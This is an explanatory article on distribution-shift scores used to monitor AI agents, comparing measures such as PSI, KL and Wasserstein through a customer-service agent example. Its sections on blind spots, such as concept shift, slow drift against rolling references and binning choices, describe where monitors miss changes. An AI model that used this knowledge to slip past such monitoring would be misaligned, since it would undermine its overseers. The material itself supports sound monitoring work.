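# Distribution-shift scores for AI agents and the brittleness of statistical risk models

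## What a distribution-shift score compares

A distribution-shift score measures how much recent data differ from earlier data. For an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text, the data may be the requests it receives, the actions it takes or the text it produces. The score is at or near zero when the recent data match the earlier data, and it grows as they diverge. Operators compute these scores because most of what they know about an agent, especially how often it fails, comes from its history, which is a reliable guide only under similar conditions. Researchers use several overlapping names for the subject, including dataset shift, data drift and concept drift.

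### The reference distribution and the current window

A distribution assigns a probability to every value a quantity can take. Imagine a customer-service agent for an online shop that can do four things with a request: look up an order, answer a question, issue a refund or delete a customer's record. The shares of the four actions over its whole history and for this month are as follows.

| Action | Historical share (P) | This month's share (Q) |
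|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Refund | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Delete a record | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The historical column is the reference distribution, P. The right-hand column is the current distribution, Q, and the batch of actions behind it is the current window. Nobody observes either distribution directly, so the operator estimates P from a reference sample and Q from the current window, dividing the count of each type of action by the total. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) uses the same setup, computing a divergence from the category shares in two samples that may differ in size. A divergence is a function of two distributions that is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. One of the simplest adds up the increases in the shares that grew. Here only deletions grew, from 0.05 to 0.15,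 so the score is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of all actions has moved from look-ups to deletions. Other formulas give more weight to the tripling of a rare action's share.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe most detectors as a sequence of four steps. The operator chooses the windows, summarises each one, computes a dissimilarity between the summaries, and converts the result to a usable scale, often with a statistical test. The summary in the example, a list of four shares, omits the order of the actions, the wording of the requests and the size of the refunds. It also pools the whole month, so a deletion share of 0.05 in the first half and 0.25 in the second gives the same 0.15 as a steady month, if both halves contain the same number of actions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical lending agent that keeps approving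 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. A test on the approval rate would not detect that change.

### Risk models, and why operators watch the mix of actions

A statistical risk model is fitted to past data and estimates the probability or cost of failure. In credit scoring, for example, a lender uses past loans with known outcomes to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default. A very simple model for the customer-service agent would multiply each action's past failure rate by that action's share, then add the results to get an expected failure rate for the whole service. This estimate can be wrong if the shares or the failure rates have changed.

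The general reason is that people fit a model to make its average loss small under the training distribution, without taking into account its loss under the distribution where the model is later used. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes this in terms of two average losses, one under each distribution. When the distributions differ, the second loss can be much larger than the first.

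Failure counts are more direct evidence than action shares, but they often come too late or are too small to be useful. A customer whose record the agent wrongly deleted may not find out until the next order, weeks later. A service that handles 2,000 cases a month and fails in one case per thousand averages two failures a month. If the failure rate doubled, the average would rise to four, but even at the old rate about one month in seven would have four or more failures by chance, so a single month with four failures would be weak evidence of a change. Action shares use all 2,000 cases, and the operator can compute them the same day. They are indirect evidence about failure, and how informative they are depends on what kind of change has taken place.

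### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be what the operator can record about a case at once, here the action, and let Y be the outcome, here whether the case turned out to do harm. The action is an output of the agent but an input to the risk model, and "input" has that second meaning in the definitions below. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of action and outcome. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the fact that it factors in two ways:

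P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the action, and P(X | Y) is the mix of actions among cases with a given outcome. The current distribution Q factors the same way, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes (Q(X) differs from P(X)), but the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same (Q(Y | X) equals P(Y | X)). Suppose a newspaper story about data brokers leads many customers to ask the shop to erase their records. Deletions rise from 0.05 to 0.15 of all actions, but each deletion is as likely to be a mistake as before. The overall failure rate may still change, because deletions and look-ups may fail at different rates, but an operator can correct the simple risk model by updating each action type's share.

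In label shift, the reverse case, the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so Q(Y) differs from P(Y) but Q(X | Y) equals P(X | Y). Suppose the harmful cases are those in which a thief has taken over a customer's account, and account theft becomes more common. Thieves and honest customers each make the same kinds of requests as before, but the proportion of thieves is higher. If thieves request deletions more often than honest customers do, the deletion share rises here too.

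Concept shift is a change in the outcome probabilities for a given input, so Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). Suppose the shop's engineers merge two databases, and deleting a customer's record now also deletes any open order. Customers make the same requests and the agent responds with the same actions in the same proportions, but some deletions that would have been harmless before now prevent a customer from receiving an order.

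A score computed from the actions alone cannot detect this last change. It compares P(X) with Q(X), which are equal after the merger, so any divergence between them is zero, whether every deletion did harm or none did. A more refined formula or a larger window would not help, because the information about harm is in the outcomes, which the score does not use. Hinder and colleagues distinguish "virtual drift", a change in P(X), from "real drift", a change in P(Y | X), and note that monitoring without labels deals only with virtual drift.

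Concept shift can coincide with a change in the inputs, and then a score may rise. González and colleagues give the example of a virus that mutates and produces different symptoms. In their study of concept shift, they hold P(X) fixed because otherwise all four factors would change at once, leaving nothing stable to learn from.

The types of shift can overlap. If thieves become more common, a given deletion request is more likely to come from a thief, so label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well. Label shift is still worth distinguishing because the stability of P(X | Y) makes it possible to correct for. González and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews, estimating what fraction of a new batch was positive. When that fraction differed by 50 percentage points between training and test data, counting the reviews a classifier labeled positive gave an average error of about 0.17.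 A method that re-estimates the class frequencies and adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match reduced the error to below 0.03. No method they tried worked well under every type of shift, and they knew of none designed for concept shift.

Real changes also tend to mix the types of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) reports that lenders can face both covariate and concept shift, with concept shift following a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and notes the criticism that neither is enough alone for common tasks. Either the newspaper story or the account thieves could have produced the shares in the table, so the shop would need outcomes to tell which type of shift it faces.

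### Batch scores, single-item scores, tests and losses

Suppose this month's window holds 1,000 actions, 150 of them deletions. The shift score of 0.10 describes the whole batch. Each action may be ordinary on its own, since the agent has deleted records all along.

An out-of-distribution score, by contrast, rates one item by how poorly it fits the reference data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the task as a hypothesis test on a sample of one, rejecting the item if a statistic computed from it falls below a threshold. Such a score might flag none of the 150 deletions individually, even though the batch has clearly shifted. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) likewise says that single-item detection suits anomalies but is poorly adapted to distribution shifts. Conversely, a batch comparison can miss a single anomaly. One request to delete every record in the shop would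 be a clear anomaly, but it would change the deletion share by at most a thousandth. The *Distribution Shift* page in the documentation for DataEval, a data-evaluation library, warns that a few anomalies can go unnoticed in a batch and treats the two kinds of detection as complementary.

Some systems check both individual inputs and the stream of decisions for shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a framework for decision models built on language models, measures how far each decision's input lies from a pool of reference inputs. The distance is between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. The framework also runs tests on the stream of decisions, one of which compares how often each label is predicted in a 50-item window with that label's reference frequency.

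A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution, so its result depends on the amount of data as well as the score. A window of 20 actions with 8 look-ups, 6 answers, 3 refunds and 3 deletions has the same shares as the table, and its score is also 0.10. But if the true deletion share were still 0.05, about one in thirteen 20-action windows would contain three or more deletions by chance, while 150 deletions in 1,000 actions would practically never occur. The larger window is therefore far stronger evidence of a change, even though the size of the change is the same in both.

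A measured fall in performance also differs from a shift score, because it requires outcomes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats shift detection as a two-sample test. It notes that distributions shift constantly in practice, that many shifts do no damage, and that the model's error on new data can't be computed directly without labels. It suggests labelling the items most characteristic of the new data and checking the model on those. In the shop, the newspaper story could raise the score while doing little harm, and the database merger would do harm even if the score stayed at zero.

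### The choice of reference

The operator has to choose the reference, and the same window yields different scores against different references. Measured against data from the agent's launch, the score shows the total change since then. It includes changes the shop made on purpose, and it stays high after they have become routine, until someone resets the reference. Measured against the data on which the shop tested the agent, the score indicates how well those tests cover current use. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reverses that comparison, measuring the evaluation set against production traffic. A category that is common in production but missing from the evaluation set then adds heavily to the score, and the remedy is a better evaluation set. For a risk model, the natural reference is the data its makers fitted it to, since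 departures from that data put its estimates in doubt.

Last month's data are a convenient reference, and comparing current data with them isolates recent change, including seasonal swings. If the operator repeats the comparison every month, the reference moves forward with the data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift detection in e-commerce, uses a reference window that moves just behind the current one on one dataset, and a fixed reference period from before the drift on another.

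A score with a rolling reference can miss a slow shift because it measures only the change since the previous month. Suppose the shop's deletion share had risen from 0.05 to 0.15 over ten months, one percentage point a month, with look-ups falling to match, and the operator had set an alarm for any score above 0.05. The rolling score would be 0.01 every month, so the alarm would never sound. A fixed reference measures the total change since the launch month, so its score would reach 0.06 in the sixth month, setting off the alarm, and 0.10 in the tenth. A growing reference, which keeps all past data and adds each new month, gives a score between the two. If every month were equally busy, that score would reach 0.055 in the tenth month and set off the alarm only then.

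Proposed schemes for monitoring agents already include rolling comparisons. *Agent Drift* (2026) builds an index of agent stability from twelve measures, one of which compares how often an agent calls each of its tools across sliding windows. If each window is compared only with its neighbour, a drift of one point a month would have very little effect on that measure.

Longer windows help somewhat. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that slow drift calls for large windows and fast drift for small ones, and that most detectors let the user set the size. If the shop compared each quarter with the previous one, the steady climb would score 0.03 instead of 0.01, which is still below the alarm threshold. The shop could catch the climb by keeping the launch month as a second, fixed reference, which for action shares means storing four more numbers.

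## Measures for categories and single numbers

The customer-service agent's score of 0.10 is the total variation distance, which is the sum of the increases in category shares. Other standard measures give 0.0159, 0.132 or 0.22 for the same data because they weight changes differently. In the formulas, p is a category's share in the reference distribution P, q is its share in the current distribution Q, and Σ means a sum over all categories.

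### Total variation

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |q − p|

Look-ups fell by 0.10 and deletions rose by 0.10, so the absolute changes sum to 0.20 and the distance is half that, 0.10. Halving avoids counting each moved case twice, in both the category that lost it and the one that gained it. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, warn that some authors omit the half, which doubles every value. They also define the distance equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, where an event can be any set of categories. In the shop's case, the share of any group of the agent's four actions has changed by at most ten percentage points.

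Total variation ranges from 0, only when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. It is also a metric, so it has the same value in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. One minus the total variation is the overlap, which is the sum across categories of the smaller of the two shares, here 0.90. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends the overlap for credit scoring because a non-technical audience can understand it without learning statistics.

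### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the population stability index

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of shares where total variation uses differences. A category's density ratio is q/p, which is 3 for deletions and 0.8 for look-ups. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average logarithm of this ratio over cases from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q/p)

For the agent this is 0.40 ln 0.8 + 0.15 ln 3 = −0.0893 + 0.1648 = 0.0755. Answers and refunds add nothing, since their ratio is 1 and ln 1 is 0. The result measures how strongly the current data favour the current shares over the old ones. A typical action this month is e^0.0755, or about 1.08, times as probable under Q as under P. These factors multiply, so after a thousand actions there is almost no doubt which list of shares produced them.

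Exchanging the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.50 ln 1.25 + 0.05 ln(1/3) = 0.1116 − 0.0549 = 0.0566

KL(Q‖P) averages over current cases, so it is most sensitive to categories that have become much more common, while KL(P‖Q) averages over past cases and is most sensitive to categories that have nearly vanished. If the agent stopped issuing refunds and answered those requests instead, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, but KL(Q‖P) would be only 0.45 ln 1.5, or 0.182. Ba recommends KL(Q‖P) as the default for monitoring because operators mainly want to know whether current cases have moved away from the model's training data. An operator who worries that the agent has stopped doing something also needs KL(P‖Q).

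Neither direction has an upper limit, and neither is a metric. Adding the two produces a symmetric measure, the population stability index (PSI):

PSI(P, Q) = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p) = KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)

For the agent, look-ups contribute 0.0223 and deletions 0.1099, for a total PSI of 0.132. Lenders have long used the PSI to check whether current applicants resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show that it is the same quantity as the Jeffreys divergence from information theory. The PSI is also used outside lending. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, includes it, and *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses it to measure how far a variable has moved from its baseline.

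The PSI is symmetric and has no upper limit, but it is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. In the shop's ten-month climb in deletions, the month-to-month total variation scores add up to the full 0.10, but the month-to-month PSI values add up to only 0.013, a tenth of the 0.132 between the first and last distributions. An operator who uses the PSI to compare each month with the one before is therefore even less likely to notice a slow climb, and cannot recover the total change by adding the monthly scores.

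### Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, M gives look-ups 0.45, answers 0.30, refunds 0.15 and deletions 0.10. The two KL divergences from M are 0.0180 and 0.0137, and half their sum, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.0159. Because M contains half of each distribution, no category's share in either distribution can be more than twice its share in M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. It is symmetric but not a metric, although its square root is a metric.

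Software may report any of several versions under the same name. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the agent's score is 0.0229. The square root of the natural-logarithm version is 0.126. Two dashboards can show values that differ by a factor of about eight for identical data if one reports the natural-logarithm version and the other reports its square root.

The chi-squared divergence divides each squared change by the reference share:

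χ²(Q, P) = Σ (q − p)² / p

Look-ups contribute 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and deletions 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, for a total of 0.22. The divergence has no upper limit. It is also not symmetric, so dividing by the current shares instead would give 0.092. Gibbs and Su note that authors differ on the order of the arguments.

For small shifts, KL in either direction is about half of chi-squared, PSI is about equal to chi-squared, and Jensen-Shannon is about an eighth of it. If only one percentage point had moved from look-ups to deletions, chi-squared would be 0.0022, PSI 0.0020, KL(Q‖P) 0.0010 and Jensen-Shannon 0.00025. These measures grow roughly with the square of a small shift, while total variation grows in proportion to it. Cutting the move from ten points to one therefore divides total variation by 10 and chi-squared by 100.

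Sudjianto and Burakov prefer PSI to Jensen-Shannon for monitoring because it is more sensitive and, in their view, missing a real shift is worse than raising a false alarm. They also point out that practitioners have decades of experience with PSI values and no comparable experience with Jensen-Shannon. That experience is a real advantage, but the extra sensitivity to small shifts is mostly a difference of scale, because the two measures are then nearly proportional. A Jensen-Shannon alarm set at one eighth of the PSI level would go off in nearly the same months as the PSI alarm. The two measures differ substantially only when some category's share has changed by a large factor.

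### How much a rare action contributes

Total variation, both KL divergences, PSI, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared all belong to one family, the f-divergences. Each has the form

D(Q, P) = Σ p f(q/p)

where f is a convex function (one that curves upwards or is straight) with f(1) = 0. Writing t for the density ratio q/p, the functions are:

- total variation: ½|t − 1|
- KL(Q‖P): t ln t
- KL(P‖Q): −ln t
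- PSI: (t − 1) ln t
- Jensen-Shannon: ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)]
- chi-squared: (t − 1)²

The formula uses only the shares and their ratios. Swapping the names "delete a record" and "greet the customer" would not change any f-divergence, so any weight that deletions receive comes from their rarity, not the damage they can do.

Each action's contribution shows how large that weight is. The raw terms of the KL divergences are misleading because some are negative. In KL(P‖Q), for example, the tripling of deletions appears as −0.0549. Adding q − p to each term of KL(P‖Q), and p − q to each term of KL(Q‖P), makes every term zero or positive. These additions sum to zero, so the totals stay the same.

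| Measure | Look-ups | Deletions | Total | Deletions' part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 | 50% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.0107 | 0.0648 | 0.0755 | 86% |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0116 | 0.0451 | 0.0566 | 80% |
| PSI | 0.0223 | 0.1099 | 0.1322 | 83% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0028 | 0.0131 | 0.0159 | 82% |
| Chi-squared | 0.0200 | 0.2000 | 0.2200 | 91% |

The share of look-ups fell by ten percentage points, which cut it by a fifth, while the share of deletions rose by ten points, which tripled it. Deletions account for at least four-fifths of the shift, allowing for rounding, under every measure except total variation.

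Gibbs and Su illustrate the same insensitivity of total variation with ten categories. They compare two distributions with a uniform one, which gives each category a share of 0.1. The first gives five categories 0.2 each, and the second gives one category 0.6 and four others 0.1 each. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 0.693 and 1.075. The second divergence is larger because the excess is concentrated in a single category.

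Some measures put more emphasis on rare actions, and others on common ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss an index that takes the largest relative change in any category. For the agent it is 2.0, from deletions alone, and they caution that such an index easily flags attributes with many small groups. They also propose an average of standardised changes that weights each category by its reference share. That average gives look-ups 0.100 and deletions only 0.023, which reverses their order of importance. No formula can settle which order is right, because that depends on what the measure is for. A shop that fears wrongful deletions would choose a measure that emphasises rare actions, while a shop that plans staffing might prefer one that emphasises common ones.

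The contributions also help to locate a shift. Ba suggests flagging any category that accounts for more than 2/r of the total, where r is the number of categories. For the four actions, this threshold is one half. When the two samples are equally large, each category accounts for the same fraction of Ba's total as of the Jensen-Shannon total, so deletions are flagged and look-ups are not. Ba also uses the sign of a contribution to show the direction of the change. This works when the reference shares are fixed and known, but when the operator estimates both distributions from samples, Ba's formula cannot give a negative contribution. The operator then has to compare p and q directly to see which way a category moved.

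A rare category dominates the PSI when it gains an appreciable number of cases, as deletions did, or when its share in one of the samples is almost zero. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that one sparse bin can overwhelm the PSI, but rarity alone is not enough. Their illustration includes an income bracket whose share of defaulting borrowers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that change adds only 0.004 ln 5, or 0.006, to the PSI.

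### A new action, and smoothing

Suppose the shop lets the agent issue discount codes for the first time. The new action makes up 2% of traffic, taking one percentage point each from look-ups and answers, and the other shares stay as in the historical column. Total variation is 0.02. Jensen-Shannon is about 0.007, nearly all of it from the new action, which contributes half its share times ln 2. KL(P‖Q), which averages over past cases, is 0.020. KL(Q‖P), PSI and chi-squared are infinite because each divides by the new action's reference share, which is zero.

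An infinite score correctly shows that the support, the set of values with positive probability, has grown. But one discount code in a million actions would produce the same infinity as a 2% share, so the score cannot rank new actions by how common they are. The finite measures can rank them, but give little extra weight to an action for being new. By Jensen-Shannon, an action the agent has never taken counts for only about half as much as the tripling of deletions, and hardly more than an action that grew from 0.01% to 2%, which would contribute about 0.0067. Operators routinely add tools to agents, so new categories will be common.

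Ba reports that some practitioners set the PSI term for an empty category to zero. The PSI for the discount codes then falls to 0.0005, which reflects only the small drops in the shares of look-ups and answers and leaves out the new action. Others merge categories until none is empty. Merging discount codes with deletions gives a PSI of 0.0073, while merging them with look-ups gives 0.0005.

Smoothing replaces each zero with a small positive number. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system that detects anomalies in maritime data, sets a floor of one in a million on every fraction before it computes the PSI. The value of the floor largely determines the score:

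| Floor on each share | PSI for the new action |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.057 |
| 0.0001 | 0.106 |
| 0.000001 | 0.199 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.337 |

The data are the same in every row, but each tenfold reduction in the floor raises the score by about 0.046 (the new action's share times ln 10). An alarm set between 0.06 and 0.33 would go off for some of these floors and not for others.

Another common method adds a constant to every count before computing the shares. If the shop adds half a case to each of the five actions, the PSI is 0.123 with 1,000 actions in the current window and 10,000 in the reference sample. With a reference sample of 1,000 and the same shares, it is 0.075, because half a case is a larger fraction of a smaller sample. Two teams can therefore apply the same rule to the same traffic and report different scores if their reference samples differ in size. Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon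 when some categories are small, since it needs no smoothing. An operator who keeps the PSI should keep the constant fixed, report it with the score, and list new categories separately with their counts.

### Amounts and other ordered values

An f-divergence treats 20 dollars and 100 dollars as separate categories and doesn't account for how far apart they are. Suppose 90% of the agent's past refunds were for 20 dollars and 10% were for 100 dollars. If 5% of all refunds move from 20 to 100 dollars this month, the total variation is 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if the same 5% moved from 20 to 10,000 dollars, although that would cost the shop far more.

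Two common measures use the order of the values. Both start from the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of cases at or below x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

KS(P, Q) = max over x of |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

At 20 dollars, F_P is 0.90 and F_Q is 0.85 in both versions, so the KS statistic is 0.05 in both. The statistic ranges from 0 to 1 and is a metric. Gibbs and Su note that applying an increasing function, such as a logarithm or a conversion to cents, to every value does not change it, so an operator can compare it across quantities in different units. Raising the large refunds from 100 to 10,000 dollars does not change it either, because it depends only on the order of the values, which stays the same.

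The Wasserstein-1 distance is the total area between the two cumulative distributions:

W₁(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

When 5% of refunds move to 100 dollars, the gap is 0.05 over a stretch of 80 dollars, so the distance is 4 dollars. When they move to 10,000 dollars, the gap extends over 9,980 dollars and the distance is 499 dollars. Equivalently, the distance is the smallest average distance that cases must travel to turn one distribution into the other, which is why engineers also call it the earth mover's distance. For two samples of the same size, it can be calculated by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the differences. With 20 refunds in each sample, the move to 100 dollars changes only one pair, by 80 dollars, so the average is 80/20, or 4 dollars.

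Wasserstein-1 is also a metric, but its upper limit is the width of the range of possible values, so it has no upper limit for amounts without a ceiling. It depends on the unit, so a distance of 4 dollars becomes 400 if the shop records cents. It also combines how many cases moved with how far they moved. The distance is 1 dollar if every refund rises by 1 dollar, or if one refund in a thousand rises by 1,000 dollars and the rest stay the same, though the two changes may have quite different causes.

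The KS statistic and Wasserstein-1 belong to a second family of measures. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines each as the largest difference between a test function's averages under the two distributions, over a specified set of functions. For KS, each function is 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it. For Wasserstein-1, the set contains every function whose output changes by no more than its input does. Total variation belongs to both this family and the f-divergences. The kernel measures used for embeddings are also in this family and use a different set of test functions.

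Neither ordered measure suits categories that have no natural order. One example, from du Pisanie and colleagues, is the channel through which a customer applies for credit, such as a branch, a website or a phone call. The agent's actions have no natural order either. If the shop lists its actions as look-ups, answers and discount codes, followed by the rest, the KS statistic for the new action is 0.02. If it lists discount codes between look-ups and answers, the statistic is 0.01.

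Wasserstein-1 can handle unordered categories if the operator supplies a distance between each pair. When all the distances are 1, it equals total variation. If a shop sets the distance between deletions and any other action to 10, and all other distances to 1, the score in the original example rises from 0.10 to 1.0. An operator can therefore build a judgement about harm into a shift score, but the quality of the score then depends on the chosen distances.

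### Weakness of the KS statistic in the tails

The KS statistic is poor at detecting changes in rare, extreme values, which often matter most for risk. Suppose 0.1% of past refunds exceeded 1,000 dollars, and now 0.5% do. Refunds that large have become five times as frequent, but the gap at 1,000 dollars is only 0.004. If the share of refunds above the old median rose from 50% to 54%, the gap there would be 0.04, ten times as large. The statistic is the largest gap alone, so a small shift in the middle can hide a large increase in extreme values.

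Random variation in samples makes this worse. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012) explain in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* that the sample's cumulative share at any point has variance u(1 − u)/N, where u is the true cumulative share at that point and N is the number of cases in the sample. This variance is largest at the median and falls to zero at both ends. A test with one threshold for the whole range must tolerate the noise at the median, so it is too lenient in the tails.

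*Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) shows that the KS test can miss extreme values. In one example, the hypothesis is that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but five of the 20 values in the sample exceed one million. Any one of the five would refute the hypothesis, yet the test does not reject it at the 10% level. Even in a larger sample, where 500 of 200,000 values exceed one million, the statistic is only 0.0025 and the test still fails to reject.

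Chicheportiche and Bouchaud divide the gap at each point by √(u(1 − u)), which gives every part of the range equal weight. In the refund example, the weighted gap is about 0.127 for the increase in large refunds and 0.08 for the change at the median, so the increase in large refunds now scores higher. In Goldman and Kaplan's sample of 200,000, the weighted statistic would be about 500 after the usual multiplication by √N, against a 95% threshold of about 3.6. A drawback of the weighted test is that its threshold rises slowly with sample size, while the ordinary test has a fixed large-sample threshold of 1.358. A simpler option is to monitor the number of cases above an amount that would worry the shop.

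### Binning

To apply an f-divergence to amounts, an operator must first divide their range into bins, which serve as categories. The operator must also choose how finely to classify actions. Merging categories can never raise an f-divergence, and it can hide a shift completely. If the shop pooled look-ups and deletions under "record operations", that category would have a share of 0.55 both historically and this month, and every f-divergence would be zero. Pooling refunds with deletions would leave total variation at 0.10 but reduce the PSI from 0.132 to 0.063, because deletions, which are rare, would be counted in a larger group.

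Grouping amounts into bins hides changes in a similar way. Suppose the shop uses one bin for refunds up to 50 dollars and another for larger refunds. If all the 100-dollar refunds became 10,000-dollar refunds, every f-divergence between the binned distributions would be zero, while the Wasserstein distance between the original amounts would be 990 dollars.

Bins can also make a small change look large. Suppose the boundary is at 20 dollars and the usual refund rises from 20 dollars to 20.01. Nine-tenths of all cases cross the boundary, so total variation is 0.90 and the PSI is infinite. The KS statistic on the original amounts is also 0.90, because these cases were all at 20 dollars and are now above it. Only the Wasserstein distance, at 0.9 cents, reflects how small the change is.

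Many systems place bin boundaries at quantiles of the reference data instead of choosing them by hand, so that each bin holds about the same number of past cases. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* does this, and *Harbormaster* uses up to ten such bins with open outer edges. Quantile bins work well for smoothly spread values but badly for refunds. At least eight of the nine inner deciles are 20 dollars, so only two or three distinct bins remain. One boundary lies exactly at this most common amount, so a change of one cent can move a refund into another bin, while the open top bin holds refunds of both 100 and 10,000 dollars. Quantile bins also weaken the symmetry of the PSI because, as Ba notes, swapping the two samples moves the boundaries and so changes the value. Fixed categories, such as an agent's actions, avoid this problem.

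Very narrow bins cause a different error. If the shop recorded varied amounts to the cent and gave each cent its own bin, two small samples from the same distribution might share hardly any bins, and total variation would be close to 1. Sudjianto and Burakov likewise warn that when bins have very few observations, sampling noise can inflate the value of the formula they identify with the PSI.

Bin width can also affect Wasserstein-1, the earth mover's distance, when it is computed from a histogram. *Nondestructive, quantitative viability analysis of 3D tissue cultures* (2023) compared a program's estimates of tissue viability with those of human experts. The study sorted the estimates into a histogram first and reports that the Jensen-Shannon, KL and earth mover's values all depended strongly on the bin width. It used steps of ten percentage points after checking that this width gave the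 experts statistically similar distributions. An operator can avoid the problem for Wasserstein-1 and KS by computing them from the original values. For the f-divergences, it helps to repeat the calculation with a few reasonable sets of bins, because a shift that appears under only one set may be an effect of where its boundaries lie.

### What each measure responds to and misses

The table assumes natural logarithms, and "none" means that the measure has no finite upper limit.

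| Measure | Upper limit | Symmetric | True metric | Responds most to | Misses or understates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | Yes | Yes | The total share of cases that changed category | Whether a rare category multiplied; the order and size of values |
| KL(Q‖P) | None | No | No | Categories that are new or have become much more common | Categories that have vanished; the order and size of values |
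| KL(P‖Q) | None | No | No | Categories that have vanished or become much rarer | New categories; the order and size of values |
| PSI | None | Yes | No | Large ratios between shares, in either direction | How common a new category is, unless smoothing supplies an answer; slow change against a rolling reference |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.693 | Yes | Only its square root | Large ratios between shares, up to a limit | The difference between a new category and one that was merely very rare |
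| Chi-squared | None | No | No | Growth in categories that were rare in the reference | Categories that have vanished; the order and size of values |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 1 | Yes | Yes | Changes near the middle of an ordered range | How far values moved; changes in the tails |
| Wasserstein-1 | Width of the range of values | Yes | Yes | The share of cases that moved times the distance they moved | Whether many cases moved a little or a few moved far |

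## Measures for text, embeddings and combinations of features

An operator can score every recorded feature separately and still miss a large change in how the features combine. Suppose the shop records whether each refund request is large and whether the customer is unverified. In the past, each answer was "yes" half the time and the two were independent. This month, every large request comes from an unverified customer and every small one from a verified customer.

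| Combination | Historical share (P) | This month's share (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, unverified | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Large, verified | 0.25 | 0 |
| Small, unverified | 0.25 | 0 |
| Small, verified | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each feature is still "yes" half the time, so every divergence computed from a single feature is 0, but the total variation over the four combinations is 0.5. If the shop loses most of its money on large refunds to unverified customers, its exposure has doubled. Hinder and colleagues note that drift can consist entirely of a change in the correlation between features, which people can hardly notice without software.

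With two features, the shop can treat each combination as a category. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a month of 2,000 cases leaves at least 99.8% of them empty. The shop could score all 190 pairs of features instead, but pairwise scores can miss a shift. For example, if three independent, evenly split features change so that the third is "yes" exactly when the first two agree, every pair still looks independent and every pairwise score is 0, but the total variation over the eight combinations is again 0.5. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who compare synthetic data with real data mostly check single features and correlation plots, partly because divergences are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

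This problem is worse for free text, because almost every request is a new combination of words. The measures below compare items by similarity, train a model to tell old items from new, or summarise embeddings by a few averages, so they don't need to count combinations.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that takes two items and returns their similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

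k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the items, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and items many bandwidths apart have a similarity near 0. The items can be rows of features or embeddings of whole texts.

The measure then combines three average similarities. As Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, its square is

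MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent items from P, Y and Y′ are independent items from Q, and E means an average. The first two terms measure how similar items are within each distribution, and the last measures how similar they are across the two. If P equals Q, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

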